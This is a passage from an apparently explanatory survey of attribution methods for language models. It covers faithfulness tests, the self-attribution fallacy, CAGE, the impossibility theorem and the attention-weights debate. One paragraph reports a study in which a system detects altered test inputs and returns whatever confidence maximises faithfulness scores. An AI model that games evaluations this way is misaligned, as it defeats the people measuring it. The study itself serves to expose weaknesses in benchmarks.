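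Holding the earlier words fixed hides their scores and can also change how the prompt tokens rank. Suppose the output is $6ac + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for two prompt tokens and $c$ for a word the model has already written. Each is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real input. If all three move together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients assigns 3 to $a$, 4 to $b$ and 3 to $c$, so $b$ looks like the more important prompt token. If $c$ stays at 1 throughout, $a$ gets 6 and $b$ still gets 4, because the score for the joint effect of $a$ and $c$ now goes entirely to $a$.

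### The self-attribution fallacy

Mixing up these settings can lead to wrong conclusions about hallucinations. Nguyen imagines someone debugging a summary that names something the source document never mentions. They run Integrated Gradients on the invented name, with the source and the half-written summary as input. Most of the score falls on the summary words just before the name, and little on the source. They might wrongly conclude that the source had nothing to do with the error.

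Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, in which scores on generated tokens are read as if they measured the prompt's influence. The scores may correctly identify which tokens made the name likely as the next word. But they could look much the same if a misleading passage in the source had led the summary to the wrong subject a sentence earlier.

To ask about the source, Nguyen would make only the source eligible, hold the summary fixed up to the invented name, and explain the name's log-probability. This fits the question better, but it leaves out any influence the source had on the name through the earlier words of the summary.

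### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured these effects with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. When the model's own earlier tokens were eligible, they received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question received 25 per cent. Making them ineligible also changed the order of the remaining tokens, as in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

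Switching from the logit to the log-probability changed the order even more, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Softmax makes a token's log-probability depend on the logits of rival tokens as well as its own. Suppose the word "when" in the bridge question adds 2 to the logits of both "1928" and "1931". The word should get credit for raising the logit of "1928" but little or no credit for its log-probability, since the probability stays at 0.73. Two people who run the same method on the same answer can therefore get noticeably different rankings just because their software explains different numbers by default.

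OLMoE also exposed a problem with Integrated Gradients itself. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small FFNs, called experts. As Integrated Gradients scales the token vectors up from zero, the router chooses experts again at each point. The output can jump when the choice changes, and gradients don't capture the jump. For example, if an output equals $x$ below 1 and $x + 5$ from 1 onward, it rises by 7 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on either side of the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only 2 of the 7, however many steps it uses.

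The scores for OLMoE therefore did not satisfy completeness. Nguyen froze the routing on 60 questions, so that every point on the path used the experts chosen for the real input, and the error shrank. But the scores then describe a model with fixed experts, which can behave differently from the real model at any point other than the real input.

Even so, the rankings contained useful information. They beat random rankings on 91 per cent of deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the output falls, and on 78 per cent of insertion tests, which put those tokens back. Random rankings are easy to beat, however. The rankings can be informative even though the totals are faulty, because a jump can make the sum wrong without changing which token comes first. Percentages such as 29 and 25 depend on the sizes of the scores, so they call for more caution than the rankings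 do.

Nguyen tested one attribution method on a few models that gave short answers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the problem seems to get worse with longer outputs. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to an 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing before it answered. As the reasoning got longer, the share of attribution it received rose from about 80 per cent to over 90, and the share of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens by attribution fell from 26 per cent to below 10.

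### Following influence through the model's own text

If the model's own text absorbs most of the score, one remedy is to explain that text too. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. It starts from any ordinary attribution method and uses it to score each generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. Ordinary practice is to throw away the scores on generated text. CAGE keeps them and proceeds as follows:

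1. Set negative scores to zero.
2. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. Wherever a generated sentence holds a share, pass it back to the sentences that influenced it, until everything has reached the prompt.

Suppose that, on the bridge question, the model first writes "Work on the bridge began in 1928" and then "So trains first crossed it in 1928." The shares might be:

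| | Building sentence | Trains sentence | Question | First generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generated sentence | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | |
| Second generated sentence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second generated sentence, after CAGE | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.26 | |

Without CAGE, someone explaining the second sentence would drop the 0.6 and find the building and trains sentences tied at 0.1. CAGE passes nine tenths of the 0.6 back to the building sentence, which ends up with $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$. For longer chains, if $A$ is the table of shares, the total influence is:

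$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Each successive power of $A$ covers paths one step longer, and the series ends because text can influence only later text. The result is a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features that some researchers draw.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the ordinary approach on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using five base methods. On deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 16 per cent on arithmetic word problems and 11 per cent on the other two datasets, which involved listing facts and answering multi-step questions.

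Their headline gain of 40 per cent on average, and 134 per cent at most, comes from a different test. They added irrelevant sentences to the word problems and measured how many of the necessary sentences got a roughly equal share of the score (between half and one and a half times an equal share). CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the base method. Averaged over the four models, their results work out to a gain of about 90 per cent for leave-one-out on sentences, 84 per cent for ReAGent and only 4 per cent for Integrated Gradients. The measure also rests on the assumption that the model relies about equally on every sentence a correct solution needs, which may not be true.

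### What the chaining assumes

CAGE treats influence as flowing from sentence to sentence in fixed proportions. Walker and Ewetz describe this as an abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. They set negative scores to zero because multiplying them along a chain flips the sign repeatedly and can cancel out real influences. In a test on 100 questions, removing this rule and the division into shares made the deletion results clearly worse for leave-one-out, but barely changed them for a method that combines attention with Integrated Gradients.

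Both rules have drawbacks for someone checking an answer. Setting negative scores to zero hides any text that counted against the answer, as in Grad-ELLM. Because the shares always add to 1, CAGE assigns the whole answer to the prompt even if the model produced the date mostly from its training.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of its scores. It masks all the chosen prompt tokens at once, measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes, and divides that change into positive and negative scores that sum to it. A total near zero would hint that the prompt had little effect. But because the response is the same in both runs, a total for the final answer alone leaves out any effect the prompt had by changing what the model wrote before the answer. CAGE tries to capture that effect.

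How a method ranks the evidence can depend heavily on how thoroughly it follows the intermediate text. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reads images, where the important evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning moved it to 51st, and adding up all the paths moved it to 2nd.

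A thorough explanation takes a long time, though, when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, therefore treats the reasoning as a single block. It scores everything before the answer, then uses the scores on the reasoning tokens as weights in one further pass that explains the reasoning. For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest older method they tried. When the model had to follow a variable through two reassignments, FlashTrace ranked 70 per cent of the key tokens in the top tenth, against 21 per cent for AttnLRP. On a search for eight separate items in a long text, both methods found less than 8 per cent of the key tokens.

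The same problem arises in conversations where a model calls tools and summarises what they return. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the record of the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tracing back turn by turn reaches the customer's earlier statement about their health, on which the refund depended. Across four models, this tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent. But language models produced the reference traces used as correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with a language model's reading of the conversation, not with what the assistant computed.

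## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested?

There is no known correct attribution to check the scores against. If people already knew which words a model had relied on, they wouldn't need the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this rules out the most obvious test, asking people whether the scores look right. Someone who approves of a high score on "1931" is thinking about how a sensible reader would answer the bridge question, so their approval measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Comparing the scores with words that people have marked as evidence has the same flaw.

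They also warn against judging an explanation by how much it helps its users. In their invented example, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The worst case may be a convincing but false explanation, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

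Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will be wrong about some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Removing words and keeping words

Most tests use ablation. If the highest-scoring words really matter, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little.

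*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers, deletion and insertion, which researchers now also use on text. The deletion test removes parts of the input in order of their attribution score, highest first, and plots the probability of the original answer. If the attribution is good, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the parts back in the same order, so a good attribution gives a large area.

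DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a similar pair of measures for text. Suppose a model labels the review "The acting is superb and the ending is moving" as positive with a probability of 0.90, and an attribution method ranks "superb" and "moving" highest. Without those two words the probability is 0.35, and with only those two words it is 0.80. Then:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{without top words}) = 0.90 - 0.35 = 0.55$$

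$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{top words only}) = 0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, although some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the words rated important were removed. Because the results depend on how many words count as "top", DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. They also report the result for random scores, since a result of 0.55 is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing any two words.

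Their results on film reviews bear out the warning about plausibility. The second column shows how well the scores picked out words that people had marked as evidence:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Match with human marking |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Attention weights | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Apart from random scores, the order is exactly reversed. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) similarly found that the passages people choose as evidence do not necessarily score well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

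A comprehensiveness of 0.55 shows that "superb" and "moving" together made a difference to this output. It doesn't test their individual scores, because swapping them would give the same result. Low comprehensiveness is also hard to interpret because, as with leave-one-out, removing one mention of a repeated date may change nothing even if the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to an assumption behind such tests, which they don't endorse, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

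### The out-of-distribution objection

Removing "superb" and "moving" leaves "The acting is and the ending is". A model trained on complete sentences may do badly on this text because the text is ungrammatical, whatever role the missing words played. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised the objection that when accuracy drops, one can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the damage to the input. The damage can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

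The objection should matter more for some tests than for others. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper about images, prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real input and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from a blank one. By the same reasoning, the objection applies more strongly to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, at least when the explanation is only a few words long.

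In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the simple version of the objection fails. For any one trained model, the change to the text clearly caused the drop. How the model would have responded if it had been trained on broken sentences is a question about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on chance factors such as the random numbers that training started from. They imagine someone training a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explaining each judgement by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training examples. Suppose the model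 gives "superb" a 0.95 chance of being positive. If one training run gives the mask token 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, "superb" gets a score of 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, though both models learned the same thing about the word.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how far this can distort the results. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish original texts from texts reduced to their top-ranked words and texts with those words removed. Their system passed originals to the ordinary model, so its answers and explanations for them normally stayed the same. For altered texts, it returned whatever confidence would give the best score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights reached 0.65 with the same method, compared with 0.38 for LIME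 without it.

This shows that a high score need not come from a better explanation. Published comparisons are not necessarily wrong, since ordinary models don't contain a detector built to cheat. Comparing scores between two models is especially risky, because one may react more strongly to broken text.

### Making blanks familiar

One remedy is to remove the top-ranked words from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. If the new model still does well, the words were not essential. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposed this method and named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the method tests the new model rather than the one being explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR favours blurry attributions.

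Another option is to train the model on incomplete texts from the start, so that the same model can both answer questions and take the test. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words missing. This cost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. Their test then goes as follows:

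1. Mask the top tenth of the words, for example.
2. Check statistically whether the model's internal vectors look like those it produces on other masked texts.
3. Compute the scores again on the masked text, and mask the next tenth.
4. Continue until nothing is left, and see whether the model does worse than it does with random masking.

Recomputing the scores handles repeated information, because removing one mention of a date makes the other important. The statistical check can detect a problem but can't rule one out. On 16 classification datasets, methods that themselves mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods. But the test works only on a model trained in this way, which excludes most models that people want to check.

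The same first author extended the idea at the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a text generator trained to fill in masked words, so a blank is a normal input for it. Its benchmark scores are within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

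The paper defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If the scores imply that a change to the input will move the logit by $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, and it really moves by $\Delta\ell$, then:

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the tolerated error, and validity means that the model's training covered the kind of change being made. Gradients fail on agreement because the effect of a tiny change needn't predict the effect of removing a word, while ablation on ordinary models fails on validity.

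Agreement depends on which changes one has in mind, as the phrase "not bad" from earlier shows. Its leave-one-out scores, 5 and 3, correctly predict what deleting either word alone will do, but not what deleting both will do. The Shapley values, 2 and 0, get the joint deletion right and both single deletions wrong. No pair of scores that simply add up could get all three right. Steerling-8B's input scores are themselves leave-one-out scores with a trained blank, so they satisfy agreement for single words by construction, but nothing guarantees it for several words at once. (The linear datamodeling score, a common measure for context attribution, tests something close to agreement on random subsets of the sources.)

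Validity is a demanding condition, and one can reasonably choose not to require it. Hase and colleagues' first point still holds, that what an ordinary model does with a broken prompt is a fact about that model. Validity matters most to someone who wants to know what the model learned, and less to someone who only wants to know whether the model would still give this answer if a certain sentence were removed.

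### Blanking words in part

If nobody can retrain the model, a gentler ablation might at least do less damage. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set a random selection of the numbers in each token's vector to zero, and let the token's score decide how many:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency test sets $q_i$ to the token's score $s_i$, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of its numbers. The comprehensiveness test sets $q_i$ to $1 - s_i$, so the same token keeps about a tenth. Both tests take the size of every score into account, whereas the older measures treat all the top words alike.

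They then compare the damage with the damage from blanking everything. If $D$ is the fall in the probability of the original answer, counted as zero when the probability rises, their formulas simplify to:

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(\text{important parts removed})}{D(\text{everything blank})}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{important parts kept})}{D(\text{everything blank})}$$

NC and NS stand for normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The film review example illustrates the normalisation, although it involved removing whole words. If a blank input gives "positive" a probability of 0.30, blanking everything lowers the probability from 0.90 by 0.60. The normalised comprehensiveness is then $0.55/0.60 = 0.92$, and the normalised sufficiency is $1 - 0.10/0.60 = 0.83$.

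To test whether the soft measures were better, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure rated a real attribution above a random one. Soft-NC did so 53 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the hard version, and Soft-NS 46 per cent, compared with 35. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low scores. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to check.

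Partial blanking also doesn't fully answer the out-of-distribution objection. A vector with a third of its numbers missing doesn't correspond to any word, and most models weren't trained on such vectors.

### A bias towards large scores

Zhao and Shan carried the soft measures over to text generators, and other researchers followed. Huang and Chan use a version that keeps or blanks each token whole, with its score as the probability of keeping it. They measure $D$ by how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift, using the Hellinger distance:

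$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

A method with larger scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the output changes less simply because more of the text is still there. In the comprehensiveness test, the same method removes more words, which also tends to improve its result.

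Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01. Both rank the words the same way, but the test keeps 47 per cent of the words on average under the first method and only 33 per cent under the second. The first would usually get a higher Soft-NS, although it reveals no more about the model.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

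$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If the target is 40 per cent, the first method's scores must be raised to a power of about 1.36 and the second's to half that, 0.68. Both methods then have scores of about 0.87, 0.29 and 0.04, so their results are identical. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

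After the correction, the result still depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, which is reasonable if their sizes are meant to be informative. A method that scored the same words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would get a different result, because raising one set of scores to a power cannot produce the other.

The bias was large in practice. On IMDb film reviews, with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients methods kept about 20. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on the uncorrected Soft-NS, but last of nine after the correction. They had no such advantage on the uncorrected Soft-NC. The bias weakens the evidence for methods that did well on the uncorrected measures, including ReAGent and Noiser. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) also chose the uncorrected measures for a toolkit because they considered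 the hard versions inaccurate.

### Different winners on different tests

Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used five datasets for the corrected measures and three for deletion and insertion. The table shows the best method on each test, with its average result and then the result for random scores:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
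|---|---|---|
| π-Soft-NC (higher is better) | Grad-ELLM: 0.92, random 0.78 | Grad-ELLM: 0.52, random 0.50 |
| π-Soft-NS (higher is better) | DeepLIFT: 0.51, random 0.43 | Gradient and gradient times input: 0.47, random 0.37 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | Value Zeroing: 0.29, random 0.23 | Attention weights: 0.30, random 0.24 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | DeepLIFT: 0.14, random 0.21 | Gradient: 0.14, random 0.22 |

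DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Value Zeroing blanks a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. Huang and Chan recorded how often the answer flipped, so their deletion and insertion scores are read in the opposite direction from those of Petsiuk and colleagues.

Huang and Chan's gradient-weighted attention method, Grad-ELLM, has the best comprehensiveness on both models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. No method is consistently best on sufficiency. Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM covers the relevant evidence broadly, while methods with sparser scores are better at picking out the few most important words.

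Grad-ELLM's lead in the table is less secure than it looks. On Llama it depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, BoolQ, where values run as high as 2.4. (Values can exceed 1 because removing some words may change the output more than blanking everything.) Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM that worked best on each dataset and model. They gave Integrated Gradients only 16 steps and stopped ReAGent after 32 rounds of replacement, far fewer than it needed in its own evaluation. When they froze the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that blanking a word could not change them, Grad-ELLM dropped to seventh of nine in comprehensiveness on Llama, though it still came first on Mistral.

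The methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, which is worrying for anyone who wants a short list of the words that mattered. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need about half of the text to do the task at all, or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly.

### Planting the evidence

Some researchers get around the lack of a known correct attribution by building a case where they know which word the model relies on. For example, a researcher could insert a made-up word, "zorvex", into many of the positive reviews in a training set and none of the negative ones, so that the model learns to associate the word with positive reviews. The researcher confirms this by adding "zorvex" to a negative review and checking that the model's answer changes to positive, then tests whether an attribution method ranks "zorvex" as the most important word.

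This test doesn't rely on human opinion about what counts as good evidence, and it avoids most of the out-of-distribution problem because the planted word is a normal input for the model. A method that misses a word known to have flipped the answer has failed on that example. Success is less informative, because a planted cue is usually a single word with a strong effect, and a method that finds it could still miss the relevant text when an answer depends on three sentences together.

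The results may not carry over to other models either. Bastings and colleagues planted cues of this kind in real datasets and concluded that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, according to a 2023 paper on masked models by Madsen and colleagues. The grammar test described earlier has the advantage of using natural sentences and unaltered models, but researchers can check that the model relies on the word in question only if they plant a cue. Someone choosing a method for the bridge question would do best to try it on the same model, with similar documents in which they have changed a date and seen the answer change with it.

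## Why can a convincing attribution still be wrong?

An attribution method can do well on ablation tests and still lead someone to a false conclusion about the model. Often the scores measure something other than what the user wants to know, and the user can't tell this from the heatmap.

### An impossibility theorem

People often read an attribution as a prediction: if a feature has a high positive score, then more of that feature should push the output up. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods such predictions can be worthless. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in 2024.)

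The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if a model that is a sum of simpler functions can be scored by scoring each function separately and adding the results. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and the model is one of these two functions:

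$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But if the input rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the output will rise or fall. Integrated Gradients gives the same score for both because the gradient of $g$ falls steadily from 3 to −1 along the path and averages 1, as it does for $f$. Adding more inputs doesn't help either. If the model adds a separate function of each other input, linearity keeps the first input's score at 1, and all the other scores are the same whether the model contains $f$ or $g$.

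Now suppose the user wants to know whether the output would rise if the input rose slightly. Sensitivity is the chance that they correctly answer yes when it would, and specificity is the chance that they correctly answer no when it wouldn't, each measured on the model that is worst for them. A person who ignores the attribution and answers yes 80 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method, however cleverly the user interprets the scores:

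$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Random answers already reach 1, which is the sense in which the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to contain pairs like $f$ and $g$, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region the question is about, so that the functions can change between that region and the baseline.

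The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead on any particular trained model. But misleading scores need not be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues give a small example using functions of the form $ax^n - x$, the simplest of which is $x^2 - x$. This function falls until $x$ reaches 0.5, then rises, but its score from a baseline of 0 stays negative until $x$ reaches 1. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for a quarter of them.

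(Other papers sometimes get the theorem wrong. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but they coexist in SHAP.)

The theorem does not cover every case. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the score reveals it. The plain gradient is not complete, and at an input of 1 it correctly gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which answers the question for tiny changes. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives impossibility results for gradients, and many of them also apply to any explanation computed from the gradient. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients loses its completeness on mixture-of-experts models, which also takes it outside the theorem, but that is hardly an advantage.

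The most useful way around this problem is to run the model again. Someone who wants to know what the model does when the input is 1.1 can run it on that input. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once people have specified exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

Their experiments used images and tables of data, not language models, and a token can't change slightly as a number can. The closest counterpart is swapping a word for a similar one. On the bridge question, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline divides up the difference in the model's output between the real prompt and a blank one. The resulting scores don't show what the model would answer if the document said that workers "finished" building in 1928 rather than "began", though a person might infer this from a high score on "began".

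### The dispute over attention weights

An older doubt is whether attention weights reflect importance at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, an earlier kind of network that reads text one word at a time in both directions, then combines the results in a single attention step. One of their models gave a film review a 0.01 chance of being positive, and its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". Without changing the rest of the network, Jain and Wallace found different weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. A reader shown a heatmap of the second set would attribute the score to a different word, and probably the wrong one.

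Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts and tasks, and randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference. The weights also agreed poorly with other attribution methods. On film reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out, although those two methods agreed much better with each other. Attention did better when a few words determined the answer, as in hospital notes about patients with diabetes, and in simpler networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention does worse in a BiLSTM because the network combines information from different words before the attention step. The vector at "waste" can then contain information from the whole review, so the weight at that position doesn't measure the importance of that word alone. The same should be true of every transformer layer after the first.

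Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes the weights, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention weights can offer an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

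They then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. It worked, although the differences were less extreme than in the earlier paper. To see whether the original weights were still better in some way, they trained a simple network that looks at each word separately, and fixed its weights in advance. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

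| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Original model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much better than the alternatives, so ordinary training seems to put attention on informative words. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they're faithful, because a word can be informative to a second network even if the first didn't rely on it.

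Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the original tests were too easy to fail. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered F1 by less than one percentage point, so shuffling the weights there was bound to change little. But they accept that the poor correlations with other methods are convincing, and that the alternative models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation.

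So the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises work by Serrano and Smith, who also found that the vectors with the largest attention weights are often not the ones that matter most to the prediction. Most of this debate was about networks with one attention step, whereas transformers have many heads in many layers. In Huang and Chan's 2026 tests on two transformers, described earlier, plain attention weights came first in one of eight comparisons. That is a respectable result for weights the model computes anyway, but it gives no reason to trust attention more than other attributions.

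### Disagreement between methods, and agreement

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

Two methods can disagree and both be right about what they measure, as with the phrase "not bad". A user with two conflicting heatmaps should ask which, if either, measures what they want to know.

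*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether agreement between several methods is a good reason to trust an attribution, using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and many features are active only on text of a recognisable kind, which makes them easier to interpret than single neurons.

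The experiment used sentences from film reviews and one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, whose vectors the autoencoder split into 32,768 features. It had these steps:

1. Train a probe to tell from the features whether a sentence is positive or negative.
2. Use SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.
3. Increase each feature inside GPT-2 and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
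4. Compare the scores with the measured changes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed used two probes, one linear and one a small neural network. On the neural network, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other over 116 features, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the three had a correlation distinguishable from zero with the direction of the effects, which was whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

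On the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly because they reduce to the same formula when the function is linear. Yet their attributions had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects. Their agreement shouldn't count as confirmation, since three methods that share a formula supply only one piece of evidence. The probe's raw weights, which involve no attribution method, correlated best with the direction of the effects, at 0.41.

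However, the low correlations don't prove that the attributions were unfaithful. The scores explained the probe, whereas the interventions changed GPT-2. If the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, even a perfect explanation of the probe would have failed this test. The study also covered only one small model, one layer and one task. Still, it shows that explaining a convenient substitute can lead to badly wrong conclusions about the language model.

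Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. In some pairs, they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in others they deleted the only sentiment word. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2 did respond to the deletions, since its logits moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of those pairs, compared with 70 per cent for insertions.

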